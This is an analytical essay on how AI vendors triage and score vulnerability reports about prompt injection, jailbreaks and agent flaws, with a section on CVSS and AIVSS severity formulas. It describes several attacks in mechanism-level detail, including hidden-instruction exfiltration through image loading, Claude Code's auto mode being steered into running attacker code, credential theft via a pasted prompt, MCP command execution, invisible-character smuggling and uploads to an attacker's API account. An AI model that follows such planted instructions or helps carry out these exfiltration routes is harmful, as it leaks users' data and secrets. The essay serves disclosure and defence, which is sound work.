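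Two of Anthropic's notes narrow the scope further. Users can switch Claude Code, its coding agent, into a mode that edits files without asking. If other software then runs those files, Anthropic holds the user responsible and doesn't count the result as a vulnerability. Anthropic also classes flaws in its GitHub Actions, the kind of product Guan attacked, as "non-core" unless the reporter shows an effect on a core product. Its earlier disclosure policy, which closed to new reports on 7 May (Anthropic, 2026), also excluded "adversarial testing of our models". Under both the earlier and current policies, later policy changes don't affect flaws already reported.

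Google and Microsoft ask who is affected. This seems the better approach for prompt injection, because a reporter can demonstrate harm to a victim without establishing which component failed. It works less well for jailbreaks, because if a chatbot gives someone usable instructions for a weapon, the people at risk may never have used the product. Vendors therefore need somewhere to send such reports, but a feedback button or an email address provides no closing status or agreed publication date, so a researcher who disagrees with the outcome has less to appeal against.

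### The dispute over prompt injection

Security specialists disagree about whether prompt injection is a vulnerability. One kind of leak is a useful test of their arguments. Suppose an assistant summarises a user's email, and an attacker sends that user a message containing instructions for the assistant. When the user asks for a summary, the assistant follows the instructions and adds an image whose web address contains the private text of the summary. The user's browser tries to load the image without the user clicking on anything, which sends the text to the attacker's server.

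In *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability*, Thacker uses this example to argue that an injection is usually only a way to deliver an attack. On this view, the flaw is that the application loads images from anywhere. The developer can make the application ask the user before loading outside content, or let it load content only from a short list of trusted sites. The assistant may still obey the attacker's message, but the attacker can no longer use the image to get the summary.

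Thacker, who hunts for bugs himself, insists on this because some companies treat reports of different flaws as duplicates when they all say "prompt injection". The same injection could make an assistant email the summary to the attacker or fetch a web page whose address contains it, and each route needs its own fix. He advises researchers to name the specific failure, such as data theft through image loading. The Edinburgh counts support this advice, since companies far more consistently accepted flaws that they described as breaches of security.

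Thacker estimates that this reasoning covers about 95% of cases, though he offers no data. His exception is an AI system that reads security logs and raises alerts. An attacker who plants text in the logs can make it ignore a real intrusion. No surrounding control would catch that unless a person reviewed every log, which would defeat the purpose of the system. The email example has a milder version of this problem. Even with image loading fixed, the attacker could still make the assistant leave an important message out of the summary or present a false one as genuine.

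Miessler (2025), in *Is Prompt Injection a Vulnerability?*, replies that the underlying flaw is the model's inability to tell instructions from data. He compares it to SQL injection, in which text typed into a website runs as a command in its database. The industry has long classed SQL injection as a vulnerability in its own right, whatever the attacker does with it. By this reasoning, the email assistant's image fix blocks one way to exploit the flaw but leaves the flaw in place, and the next feature the developer adds may create another way to exploit it.

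Miessler acknowledges a weak point in the comparison. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which pass commands and user input to the database separately, but language models have no equivalent. He answers that a risk is still a vulnerability even if an organisation has to accept it, and that calling it inherent discourages people from looking for safer designs. That is a good argument for listing prompt injection among a product's known risks, but it doesn't give a bounty programme anything to fix. Miessler concedes this in a note, writing that bounty reports should demonstrate a specific attack and its impact. In practice, he and Thacker would want the same report about the leaking image.

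*There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection* objects instead to the secrecy that vendors ask for. If the vendor responded to the leaking summary by blocking the wording of the attacker's email, another wording would get through, often on the same day, according to the post, and users would wrongly believe the problem was gone. The post recommends handling injections like malware, whose variants defenders share openly without reporting each one to Microsoft or Apple, and keeping private disclosure for mistakes in an agent's architecture.

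For the email assistant, that means reporting the image loading privately, because the vendor can fix it, and treating the particular wording as a demonstration that users are entitled to see. The argument is convincing about fixes that block only one wording. The malware comparison is less convincing, because defenders can share a hash, a short fingerprint that identifies a malicious file without containing it, whereas a reworded injection no longer matches its fingerprint. Publishing the full text before the vendor fixed the image loading would mostly help attackers.

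The five companies would probably not treat this leak alike. Google's example of a qualifying bug is very close to it, and Microsoft's definition of prompt injection covers the theft of another user's data. OpenAI would accept it if it worked at least half the time, but under a programme for risks that needn't count as security vulnerabilities. Anthropic's decision might depend on whether the reporter described the flaw as an application loading images from strangers or as a model obeying strangers' instructions. GitHub's decision is the hardest to predict. If one of its agents leaked a private repository in this way, the injection itself would be ineligible, and the reporter would have to argue that sending the contents to a stranger's server counts as reaching outside the repository.

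## The reasons vendors give for declining a report

Vendors have good reason to decline many reports, because the attack works only if the attacker already has access that the product was never designed to prevent. Someone who can edit a program's settings, or persuade its owner to run a malicious command, can usually make it misbehave without breaking any protection the vendor offered. Security engineers use the term "trust boundary" for the line between what a product trusts and what it defends against.

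Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering post from May 2026, describes cases on both sides of such a boundary. When a programmer opens a folder of code, Claude Code asks whether they trust it. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported three ways to make Claude Code run an attacker's code before the programmer had answered. In the simplest, a downloaded project contained a settings file with a command that ran at start-up. Anthropic fixed all three by making Claude Code wait for the answer before it acts on such files. These were vulnerabilities because the programmer hadn't yet agreed to anything.

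In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague by emailing them a prompt to paste into Claude Code. Among routine steps, the prompt included an instruction to send the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. A vendor could fairly decline an outside report based on this trick because the instruction came from the user, and Anthropic points out that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same. But Anthropic's engineers learned from the exercise that only limits on the files and network addresses Claude could reach would have stopped the theft.

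This defence is strongest when users know what they have agreed to. It is weaker when the vendor made the choice for them or when they could not realistically have seen the danger.

### Working as designed

Claude Code used to ask users for permission before running most commands. In auto mode, a classifier (a model that sorts actions into acceptable and dangerous) checks each action instead, and is meant to block any that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in this mode from 14 August.

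On 26 August, security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack on Claude Code's auto mode that ran his code on the user's machine. It started with a request to summarise a web page, according to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*. Rehberger had designed the page to make Claude's usual reading tool fail. Claude switched to another tool and downloaded an archive containing encoded records and a program for decoding them. It refused to run a stranger's program and wrote its own decoder, a safety decision that Rehberger called "the exploit path". He had also included a file with the same name as one of Python's standard components, and Claude's decoder loaded that file instead of the real one.

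Rehberger ran three variants of the attack five times each, with success rates between 60% and 80%. Crosley, in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, gives the counts as three, three and four, or ten successes in fifteen runs. Fifteen runs are too few for a precise rate, as Rehberger acknowledges, but enough to show that the attack wasn't a fluke.

Anthropic closed the report as informative. In Rehberger's paraphrase, the company answered that auto mode exists for convenience and that its "best-effort classifier" doesn't guarantee security. Crosley also attributes to Anthropic the view that the real boundary is isolation, meaning operating-system and network limits on the agent, but The Next Web presents this as Rehberger's own conclusion. Either way, both sides accept that defences in the model can't guarantee security. Anthropic had written in May that such defences "will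 never be 100% effective".

Anthropic's answer has a lot of merit. A classifier makes mistakes even when it works as intended, and Anthropic had published some of this classifier's error rates. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, wrote attacks to defeat the classifier, and Anthropic strengthened it in response, but it still missed 7% of the attacks. If every miss counted as a vulnerability, researchers could keep producing reports indefinitely, no matter how many repairs Anthropic made.

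The older method, asking users to approve each request, also stopped fewer dangerous commands. Users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. In a study that Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among the ordinary requests, and 13.6% refused it. Auto mode blocked the same commands 89% of the time. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

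Rehberger's attack would have been hard for a person to catch too because, as Crosley explains, each step looks harmless and the danger comes from the combination. In *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepts a reader's point that this wasn't a classic prompt injection, because Claude never followed a malicious instruction. A filter for planted instructions would have detected none.

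Rehberger's reply concerns what Anthropic had told its users. Anthropic had announced that none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against its models in auto mode. An outside firm, Trajectory Labs, ran 72 scenarios ten times each without showing them to Anthropic beforehand. This was a serious test, but the attacks had been optimised against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and the result doesn't predict how well auto mode will resist an attacker who studies it and adapts. Anthropic reported that in another test of Opus 4.7, attackers succeeded about 0.1% of the time with a single attempt, but 5% to 6% of the time when they could adapt over 100 attempts.

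Cat Wu of Anthropic had gone further than the announcement, saying "we've pretty much mitigated every attack" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*). Rehberger thinks messages like this don't fit with declining the report. Crosley thinks declining it was the honest part, and that Anthropic should never have marketed the zero figure as a property of the product.

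Users who keep the default settings are trusting the vendor's choice, not accepting a risk as they would by deliberately turning on a risky mode. They can reasonably assume that the default is fit for ordinary uses such as summarising a web page. Anthropic did say that auto mode "does not eliminate risk", but it recommended manual review of Claude's actions only for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. Someone who followed that advice would still have been open to Rehberger's attack.

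Anthropic could therefore reasonably say that a missed attack isn't a vulnerability in the classifier, but that doesn't justify making auto mode the default. If isolation is the real protection, people who never chose auto mode should get isolation with it, or at least a clear notice that they don't have it. Claude Code already has a sandbox that blocks network access unless the user allows it. The sandbox evidently wasn't confining Rehberger's sessions, because his code could fetch more software from his server.

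In a few of the report's runs, Claude noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the command. That looks like an ordinary defect, which Anthropic could fix without promising to catch every attack. Anthropic did tighten auto mode on 1 September. For instance, it no longer automatically approves attempts to fetch cloud credentials. Crosley points out that nothing in the release notes indicates that the changes would have stopped Rehberger's attack.

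### The developer must secure it

Anthropic created the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect AI applications to outside tools and data. A small program called a server provides each connection. If the server is on the same machine, the application starts it by running a command from its settings. Anthropic's official software kits, which developers build into their applications, run whatever command they receive. If the command doesn't start a server, the kit returns an error, but only after the command has run.

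In April 2026, OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* called this a critical flaw at the core of the protocol. OX had run commands on six live platforms and obtained more than ten CVEs for products built on MCP. It repeatedly asked Anthropic to change the design. According to OX, Anthropic declined, saying that the design was a secure default and that developers were responsible for checking input. VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* notes that the only word Anthropic itself put on record was "expected".

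OX's estimate that the vulnerable total is "up to 200,000" is weak. OX counted more than 7,000 publicly reachable servers and didn't explain how it got from that count to the estimate. VentureBeat describes the estimate, which is nearly thirty times the count, as an extrapolation from it. Also, a system that uses Anthropic's kit is vulnerable only if an attacker has some way to change the command.

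Smimite makes this the main objection to OX's account in *The 'mother of all AI supply chains' advisory*. Smimite blames applications that let outsiders influence their settings, and considers it "a little generous" to call the flaw "the core of MCP". Smimite works on a product that has its own MCP server and so has an interest in reassuring customers, but the reasoning is sound. That server never starts other servers, so there is no command for an attacker to change.

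Anthropic could add that any tool for starting programs has to run commands. Most programming languages have a function that does this, and people don't consider the function itself vulnerable when a developer passes it untrusted text. The Model Context Protocol project makes a similar distinction in its security policy. It accepts reports of injection bugs in the official kits, but treats attacks between an application and a server on the same machine as a consequence of intended behaviour.

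OX replies that a safer design would take very little effort. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* describes two suggestions the company made to Anthropic. Developers could set a list of commands in advance and let users choose only from it. Or the kit could refuse to run arbitrary commands unless the developer switched on an option with an alarming name. The second suggestion wouldn't stop a determined or careless developer, but it would make the danger hard to overlook.

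OX overstates what such changes would achieve when it says that one of them would "instantly" protect every project built on the kits. The makers of Flowise, a tool for building AI applications, had foreseen the problem and permitted only certain commands, but in its own research OX got around this in one step by using an option of a permitted command to run a forbidden one. A list of approved programs in Anthropic's kit could fail in the same way. Approving only complete commands would be much safer but would limit what developers could build. TechTalks' *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)* identifies flexibility as the core of the vendors' case.

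Some of the products OX tested were clearly at fault, regardless of whether the protocol was too. LangFlow, an open-source tool that IBM owns, let anyone who could reach it add a server without logging in, and OX found more than 915 copies on the public internet. Letta, a platform for building agents, offered only remote servers on its web page, but its own machines also accepted commands for starting local ones. Windsurf, a code editor, let its AI agent edit the file that lists MCP servers. A malicious web page could get the agent to add an entry, and Windsurf then ran the command in that entry without asking the user.

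OX's announcement lists ten affected products, only three of which had been patched when it was published. Several other companies gave answers similar to Anthropic's. The replies in the table come from flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, and some may be paraphrases.

| Who replied | What they make | Reply in substance |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The protocol and its official kits | The behaviour is expected |
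| FastMCP | A library for building on MCP | Not a vulnerability, because the specification calls for it |
| LangChain | A framework for AI applications | The application's author must check untrusted input |
| Cursor | A code editor | By design, because the user must accept the change to the settings |
| Google | Gemini CLI, a coding agent | A known issue, with no CVE and no fix planned soon |

TechTalks reports that Microsoft also called the behaviour expected, and that makers of code editors argue users must actively trust the projects they open. Each reply is defensible on its own, but together they leave much of the security work to application authors, who may not know about the risk, and to users, who are asked to approve a change they may not understand. Cursor's answer relies on users clicking to approve. Anthropic's testers gave the same kind of approval to a dangerous command about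 86% of the time.

Much of the insecure software around MCP has flaws unrelated to how MCP starts servers. Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All* used AI to search more than 19,000 public code repositories for MCP servers and estimated that between 600 and 1,650 contained exploitable flaws. Many were well-known mistakes, such as SQL injection and path traversal, which lets an attacker reach files outside the intended folder. Anthropic couldn't fix those by redesigning the protocol. Vendors also have a reason to be wary of alarming totals, because only 4.1% of the flaws the AI identified in the study were exploitable.

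Anthropic is right that the protocol does what its designers intended and that the vulnerabilities are in products that let strangers choose the command. But this is a poor reason to reject the option with the alarming name, because OX's findings suggest that CISA's warning about relying on customers to take precautions also applies to relying on developers.

### Social engineering

Some text characters are invisible on screen but still reach a language model. In a technique called ASCII smuggling, an attacker uses them to hide instructions in text that looks harmless. When the security company FireTail tested several chatbots in 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude appeared to remove the characters, while Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek did not, according to Cybersecurity News' *ASCII Smuggling Attack Gemini*.

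FireTail reported the problem to Google on 18 September 2025 and received a "no action" response. BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability* quotes Google's explanation that the attack "can only result in social engineering", which means deceiving a person into doing something harmful.

*ASCII Smuggling in Google Gemini*, by vict0ni, describes a demonstration that used Gemini's access to Google's calendar and email. An attacker sends a calendar invitation with hidden characters. The victim opens the event and sees the title "Meeting", but Gemini also reads the hidden text when it tells the victim about the event. In another example, a product review contains a hidden line about a scam website. A shopper would see only praise for a phone, but an AI summary could recommend the website.

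Google can argue that these attacks only work if the victim believes something false and acts on it. A scammer could put the same lie in an ordinary invitation, and removing invisible characters wouldn't stop that. The refusal also fits Google's bounty rules, because a misleading summary doesn't change a victim's account or leak their data.

But in these examples, the false information comes from an assistant the victim has reason to trust. A careful person might notice an odd sender or a suspicious link in an ordinary scam, but here they would find nothing wrong even if they checked the original. The word "only" is also doubtful, because hidden instructions could do more than deceive if Gemini can act on the victim's email and calendar.

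Social engineering was a poor reason for Google to decline FireTail's report. People have little use for an assistant that acts on text they can't see, and three competing products already seemed to remove such text. A better reason was that the demonstrations didn't show a changed account or stolen data. Giving that reason would have told FireTail what further evidence to look for, whereas calling the whole attack social engineering implies that no further evidence would matter.

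### Not reproducible

When ChatGPT summarises a web page, it can display the page's links and images as live parts of its own answer. An attacker who controls the page can use this to show the reader a fake OpenAI security alert that links to a fraudulent site. Andi Ahmeti of the security company Permiso published this attack under the name ChatGPhish on 29 May 2026, according to CloudEagle's *ChatGPhish* (2026).

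Permiso reported the ChatGPhish attack to OpenAI through Bugcrowd on 29 April. According to Expert Insights' *ChatGPT Can Be Tricked Into Delivering Phishing Links From Any Web Page*, OpenAI marked the first report "Not Reproducible", and Permiso then sent a revised one. eWeek's *‘ChatGPhish’ Attack Turns ChatGPT Summaries Into Phishing Lures* reports that there was apparently still no fix a month later, despite the two submissions and a follow-up about the impact. The Register reproduced the attack on the day Permiso published it.

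A reviewer who can't reproduce an attack has a legitimate difficulty, because engineers need to see a fault before they can tell whether they have repaired it. The attack may fail because a model's answers vary or because the report leaves out a necessary step. Permiso revised its report, and the first version may have been incomplete.

Permiso's evidence was fairly strong, however. The researchers first used a page on GitHub, then repeated the test on a marketing page of their own to check that GitHub wasn't the cause, and got identical results. The Register also got the attack to work a month later, so it's unlikely that it depended on something peculiar to Permiso's set-up.

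A reviewer can also test the attack's two parts separately. First, the model has to copy a link or image from the web page into its summary, which it may do on one try and not the next. Then the ChatGPT website, which is ordinary software, has to display it as a working link or image. A reviewer could check the display without relying on the model to copy the link. If the website shows an untrusted link as though it came from OpenAI, it needs fixing even if the first few summaries omit the link.

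Calling this "social engineering" would also have been an incomplete answer, because the fake alert has to fool someone but an image loads by itself. In one of Permiso's tests, each time the answer was displayed, it sent the time and the reader's internet address and browser details to a server the attacker controlled.

A vendor that finds a report "not reproducible" would do better to ask the researcher another question than to close the report. A reviewer's failed test can also damage the Bugcrowd record of a researcher who was right. The vendor could reduce this risk by stating which version it tested and how many times it tried. With those details, Permiso could have tested the same version, and both sides would have known whether their results differed by chance or because they had tested different versions.

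Some reporters don't even get a refusal to dispute. OX told LangFlow's maintainers on 11 January 2026 that strangers could take over its servers, and tried several ways of reaching them over the next two months. The maintainers first acknowledged the report directly on 18 March, 66 days after OX sent it. CISA and its partners recommend acknowledging reports within a few days.

### Wrong channel

In October 2025, ten months before his attack on auto mode, Rehberger found a way to steal files and conversations from Claude users. Claude could run code in an isolated environment on Anthropic's servers, and Anthropic had recently allowed that code to make some network connections. The default setting was labelled "Package managers only", which suggests that Claude could do little more than download standard software. But the list of approved addresses also included Anthropic's service for developers,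 according to *Claude Pirate*, the account on Rehberger's blog, Embrace The Red.

The attack began when a user asked Claude to analyse a malicious document. Hidden instructions told Claude to save the user's last conversation as a file and upload it to Anthropic's service with the attacker's access key, which placed the file in the attacker's account. The network filter allowed the upload because it checked only the destination, and Anthropic's service was permitted.

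Rehberger reported this through HackerOne on 25 October. Anthropic closed the report an hour later as "explicitly out of scope", saying it was a model safety issue. On 30 October it told him that data theft of this kind was in scope and that it should not have closed the report, which it blamed on a "process hiccup".

The mistaken ruling had some logic to it. Claude followed instructions it should have ignored, and a reviewer who saw that as the whole problem might well send the report to the people who train the model. Anthropic had also warned in its documentation that Claude could be tricked into sending information to outsiders, and had advised users to watch it and stop it if it used data unexpectedly. But the attack also relied on the network filter, ordinary software that Anthropic had built and configured. Rehberger distinguished safety, which "protects you from accidents," from security,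 which "protects you from adversaries."

Neither Rehberger's account nor the press coverage mentions any new technical evidence between the two decisions. SecurityWeek reports that, after he published, Anthropic told him the flaw was in scope. The timing fits Schneier's argument that private reporting depends on the threat of publication, but it doesn't prove that publicity caused the reversal, since someone at Anthropic may have caught the mistake independently. GitHub, by contrast, reversed its decision after Guan sent it the code of the filter he'd defeated.

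Anthropic didn't fix the flaw quickly after accepting the report. In January 2026 it released a preview of Claude Cowork, an agent that works with files on a user's computer. Two days later, *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, by the security company PromptArmor, showed that the same upload route worked there. PromptArmor used a document with hidden text to make Cowork send a loan estimate containing partial social security numbers to an attacker's account, without anyone approving the upload. PromptArmor said Anthropic had acknowledged the original flaw but not fixed it.

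Anthropic described its fix for Cowork in the May engineering post. A program inside Cowork's isolated environment now checks each request to Anthropic's service and rejects any that carries someone else's key. Rehberger had suggested a similar fix in October, letting Claude communicate only with the logged-in user's account. "The sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated," the engineers wrote of the original design. They fixed the flaw without changing the model, so the first reviewer was wrong to treat the report as purely a matter of model safety.

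## How severity is scored and what it pays

A vendor that accepts a report must then decide how severe the flaw is and how much to pay for it. These decisions are less closely linked than reporters tend to expect. Guan, for example, received $100 for a flaw that scored 9.4 out of 10.

The score usually comes from CVSS, a system maintained by FIRST, an international association of security response teams. Version 3.1, from 2019, remains in wide use alongside version 4.0, from 2023. Both start from a base score, which should stay the same over time and from one customer to the next. Further metrics adjust it for things that vary, such as whether a fix exists or how much a particular customer stands to lose. People who quote a CVSS score nearly always mean the base score.

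### The CVSS 3.1 formula

A scorer makes eight judgements about the flaw. FIRST's *CVSS v3.1 Specification Document* gives most of the possible answers a fixed weight.

| Metric | What the scorer judges | Answers and weights |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector (AV) | How close the attacker must get | Network 0.85, adjacent network 0.62, local 0.55, physical 0.20 |
| Attack Complexity (AC) | Whether success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
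| Privileges Required (PR) | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 |
| User Interaction (UI) | Whether someone other than the attacker must take part | None 0.85, required 0.62 |
| Scope (S) | Whether the harm reaches systems beyond the vulnerable component's own authority | Unchanged or changed; selects the formula |
| Confidentiality (C) | How much secret information leaks | None 0, low 0.22, high 0.56 |
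| Integrity (I) | How much the attacker can alter | None 0, low 0.22, high 0.56 |
| Availability (A) | How far the attacker can disrupt the service | None 0, low 0.22, high 0.56 |

The calculation, which NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* sets out, first combines the three kinds of loss:

Combined loss = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)

One high loss gives 0.56, two give 0.81 and three give 0.91, so each further loss adds less than the one before. When scope is unchanged, the rest is simple:

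Impact = 6.42 × combined loss

Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

Base score = impact + exploitability, up to a maximum of 10

The result always rounds up to one decimal place, so 4.02 becomes 4.1. If the impact is zero, the score is zero, however easy the attack is.

When scope is changed, the impact formula becomes 7.52 × (combined loss − 0.029) − 3.25 × (combined loss − 0.02)^15. The scorer then multiplies the sum of impact and exploitability by 1.08 and again caps the result at 10. The weights for low and high privileges also rise, to 0.68 and 0.50.

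Scores from 0.1 to 3.9 count as low, 4.0 to 6.9 as medium, 7.0 to 8.9 as high, and 9.0 or more as critical.

### Three scores for the same attack

Suppose a coding agent reads the issues that strangers post on a project. It holds a token that can change the project's code and a key to a paid AI model. A stranger posts an issue with hidden instructions, and the agent publishes both credentials.

A scorer who takes the most serious view would write AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:N/S:U/C:H/I:H/A:L. The attacker works over the internet and needs no account on the project and no help from anyone. The secrets leak, and the attacker can use the token to rewrite the code and could use up the model quota, interrupting the service for a while. The combined loss is 1 − 0.44 × 0.44 × 0.78, or 0.849, which makes the impact 5.45. Exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or 3.89. The sum is 9.34, which rounds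 up to 9.4.

Another scorer might say that the attack is hard because the model often ignores such instructions, and that a maintainer has to set the agent to work on the issue. Scoring these as AC:H and UI:R cuts exploitability to 1.62 and the score to 7.1. If the scorer also counts only the leaked secrets, and treats anything the thief does with them as a separate attack, the impact falls to 3.60 and the score to 5.3. The rating drops from critical to medium even though the scorers agree on what the agent did.

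The attack vector is fairly easy to score here. Attack complexity is harder, because FIRST reserves "low" for attacks that an attacker can expect to repeat successfully. Rehberger's attack on auto mode, which worked in ten runs out of fifteen, probably qualifies as low. An injection that works one time in twenty might not, unless the attacker can keep trying.

FIRST also tells scorers that if an attack needs a particular configuration, they should assume the product has it. This helps explain how Guan's attack on Claude could score 9.4 even though GitHub's default settings would have kept many outsiders away from the secrets. The score still depends on who could have carried out the attack. If only a collaborator could have, the privileges required were low instead of none, and that change alone lowers the example's score from 9.4 to 8.3.

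User interaction may be the hardest factor to judge for an agent, because someone has nearly always asked it to do something. 0DIN, a bounty programme that buys flaws in many companies' AI products, faced this problem when it wrote its own rating scheme. *0DIN Expands* (Eddings, 2026) lists persuading a victim to review a pull request as "active deception", the least serious way to deliver an attack. Yet its example of a top-value report is a malicious GitHub issue that steals secrets with "no user action beyond having the agent review the issue". The distinction presumably depends on whether the attacker had to persuade someone to start the review. A maintainer who assigns the agent an issue as part of routine work falls somewhere between the two.

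To score integrity, FIRST asks scorers to use the final outcome they're confident an attacker could achieve. An attacker with a token that can write to the project could predictably alter its code, so the score of 5.3 would be too low in this example. It would be about right if the agent had leaked only a read-only token. The vendor can determine which case applies by checking what the stolen token allowed.

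All three scores are calculated with scope set to unchanged, which is also debatable, because an agent's credentials usually give access to systems other than the agent. Setting scope to changed raises the 9.4 to 10.0 and the 5.3 to 6.1.

### What version 4.0 changed

FIRST dropped the scope metric in *Common Vulnerability Scoring System Version 4.0*. Scorers now rate losses to the vulnerable system separately from losses to other systems. For the coding agent, they would rate losses to the agent itself and, separately, losses to the code and accounts that can be reached with its credentials.

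Version 4.0 also splits user interaction into passive and active. Tenable's *CVSSv4 is coming* describes passive interaction as typically involuntary, which fits a maintainer who assigns an issue containing instructions they can't see. A new metric, Attack Requirements, records whether the attack works only when the target is in a specific condition. Tenable's example is a file transfer program that is vulnerable only when it uses a protocol its default settings don't allow.

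FIRST also replaced the formula. Experts ranked groups of similar flaws by severity, a table gives each group a score, and a method places each flaw within its group. FIRST also introduced labels that show which metrics a score includes, which it said would reinforce that CVSS is more than the base score. CVSS-B is the base score alone, and CVSS-BTE also accounts for current threats and the customer's environment.

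These changes would remove some of the argument over the coding agent. They wouldn't tell anyone how often the attack works.

### Where CVSS fits AI products badly

Attack complexity is the only base metric in version 3.1 that comes close to measuring a success rate, and it has just two settings, low and high. Changing it from low to high lowers the example's score from 9.4 to 7.7, whether the injection fails 10% or 99% of the time. Scorers also have nowhere to record the consequences of a failed attempt for the attacker, even though an unreliable injection is much less of a threat if the first failure alerts the maintainer.

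Some vendors set a threshold instead, as OpenAI does with its 50% rule. For flaws in which small changes to an input make a model err, Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023) similarly required the changes to work consistently. Publishing the number of attempts and successes beside the score, as Rehberger did, would be more useful.

The harm from an injection also depends on which tools the customer has connected. If a company's agent can read only some unimportant internal notes, the same injection would score 5.3, because it would cause only a low loss of confidentiality. FIRST says that a base score assumes the reasonable worst case across deployments, and that customers can use the environmental metrics to rescore the flaw for their own systems. Its *CVSS v3.1 User Guide* warns against using a base score alone to judge risk. But a customer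 can't rescore a flaw without knowing which tools and permissions made it severe. The score doesn't include that information, and the vector, the string of letters behind the score, adds only a little.

Severity scoring works worst for flaws in a model's behaviour. If a jailbreak produces instructions for a weapon, no customer has lost data, no system has changed and the service still works, so the impact is zero and so is the score. A scorer could instead treat the model's safety rules as something whose integrity the attacker has damaged. If the scorer rates that damage as low, an otherwise easy attack scores 5.3, the same as a leak of unimportant notes, but under either approach the score doesn't depend on how dangerous the weapon is.

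0DIN scores jailbreaks with a formula of its own:

Score = 10 × (0.25 × vendors + 0.15 × models + 0.3 × range + 0.3 × fidelity)

"Vendors" and "models" are the shares of vendors and models that the jailbreak affects, "range" is how well it adapts to different forbidden subjects, and "fidelity" is the quality of the forbidden output. A jailbreak that worked on a tenth of vendors and a tenth of models but was otherwise perfect would score 6.4. Eddings rewards range on the reasoning that a trick that works on only one subject probably exploits a narrow gap in training, while one that works on several subjects suggests a deeper weakness. The formula at least measures relevant qualities, though it doesn't directly account for how dangerous the subject is. Eddings scores agent flaws under a separate scheme because these measures don't suit them.

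### How other schemes would rate the coding agent

Microsoft's scale for AI flaws relies on far fewer debatable judgements. Microsoft rates a prompt injection as critical if it steals another user's data, or takes privileged actions for that user, without the user doing anything. If the user has to click at least once, the rating falls one level, to important. Microsoft also considers how easy the flaw is to exploit, but doesn't publish a formula for that.

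Bugcrowd's Vulnerability Rating Taxonomy gives each category of flaw a baseline priority. Version 1.15, from March 2025, lists prompt injection as P1, the highest. Bugcrowd says customers may modify these ratings to suit their business and tolerance for risk. A default of P1 is generous to reporters, but it doesn't depend on what the injection achieves, so a vendor will often have good reason to lower it.

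Google's older abuse programme, which covered AI flaws until October 2025, based rewards directly on judgements of a flaw's impact and probability. Google rated impact by the potential harm and the number of users at risk, and probability by what the attacker needed beforehand and how likely the victim was to notice. Rewards ranged from hall-of-fame credit alone to $13,337.

The table applies these schemes to the three views of the coding agent. Google's column depends on what counts as "medium", which a reward panel might judge differently.

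| View of the attack | CVSS 3.1 | Microsoft | Bugcrowd default | Google's older table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy and automatic, with full consequences | 9.4 (critical) | Critical | P1 | Up to $13,337 (high impact, high probability) |
| Hard, and needs a maintainer's action | 7.1 (high) | Important | P1 | $3,133.70 to $5,000 (high impact, medium probability) |
| The same, counting only the leaked secrets | 5.3 (medium) | Important | P1 | $1,337 (medium impact, medium probability) |

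Under Microsoft's scheme, the dispute over integrity doesn't affect the rating, because stealing the data is enough. The rating depends on the outcome of the dispute over the maintainer's click.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, has tried to extend CVSS instead of replacing it. Version 0.8 of its scoring system for AI agents, AIVSS, came out in March 2026. It starts from a CVSS 4.0 score and adds part of the remaining distance to 10, depending on what the agent can do:

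AIVSS = (CVSS + (10 − CVSS) × F/10 × T) × M

F is the sum of the scores for ten traits of the agent, such as autonomy, access to tools and long-term memory, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. T is 1 if attackers are already using the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. M accounts for existing protections, multiplying the score by 0.83 if they are partial and 0.67 if they are strong.

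The coding agent might get full marks for autonomy, tools, control by ordinary language, unpredictability and the ability to write and run code. It might get half marks for its use of context and for how hard its decisions are to trace, and none for the other three traits, so F would be 6. OWASP's examples include two CVSS 4.0 vectors very close to the first two views in the table, with scores of 9.3 and 7.4. They differ mainly in how much the attacker reduces availability. With those scores as starting points and no credit for protections, the coding agent scores 9.7 on the serious view and 8.9 on the sceptical one.

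AIVSS has therefore more than halved the gap between the two scorers, but mostly by raising both scores towards the top of the scale. OWASP's examples include a poisoned database that rises from 5.8 to 8.9 and an attack on a water treatment agent that rises from 6.9 to 9.2. If most agent flaws are scored as high or critical, the scores don't help much in deciding which to fix first. OWASP also advises treating scores in the same band, such as 9.4 and 9.7, as equivalent, and this applies well beyond its own system. By that standard, Anthropic's change from 9.3 to 9.4 after Guan's second demonstration made no practical difference.

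The protections factor adds a new point of dispute. If the vendor rates its protections as strong, the 9.7 falls to 6.5. No flaw could then score more than 6.7, so a vendor could keep every flaw in a product out of the high band with one favourable rating of its own protections. OWASP tries to prevent this by assuming protections are weak unless the assessor can show that they work under realistic attack. It also calls the 0.67 multiplier provisional.

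AIVSS doesn't solve the problem of success rates either. OWASP writes that assessment needs to shift from "exploitability" to "probability", but the unpredictability trait in AIVSS describes how the agent behaves rather than how often an attack succeeds. An erratic agent gets a higher score even if its behaviour makes a particular attack fail most of the time.

### What the score is worth in money

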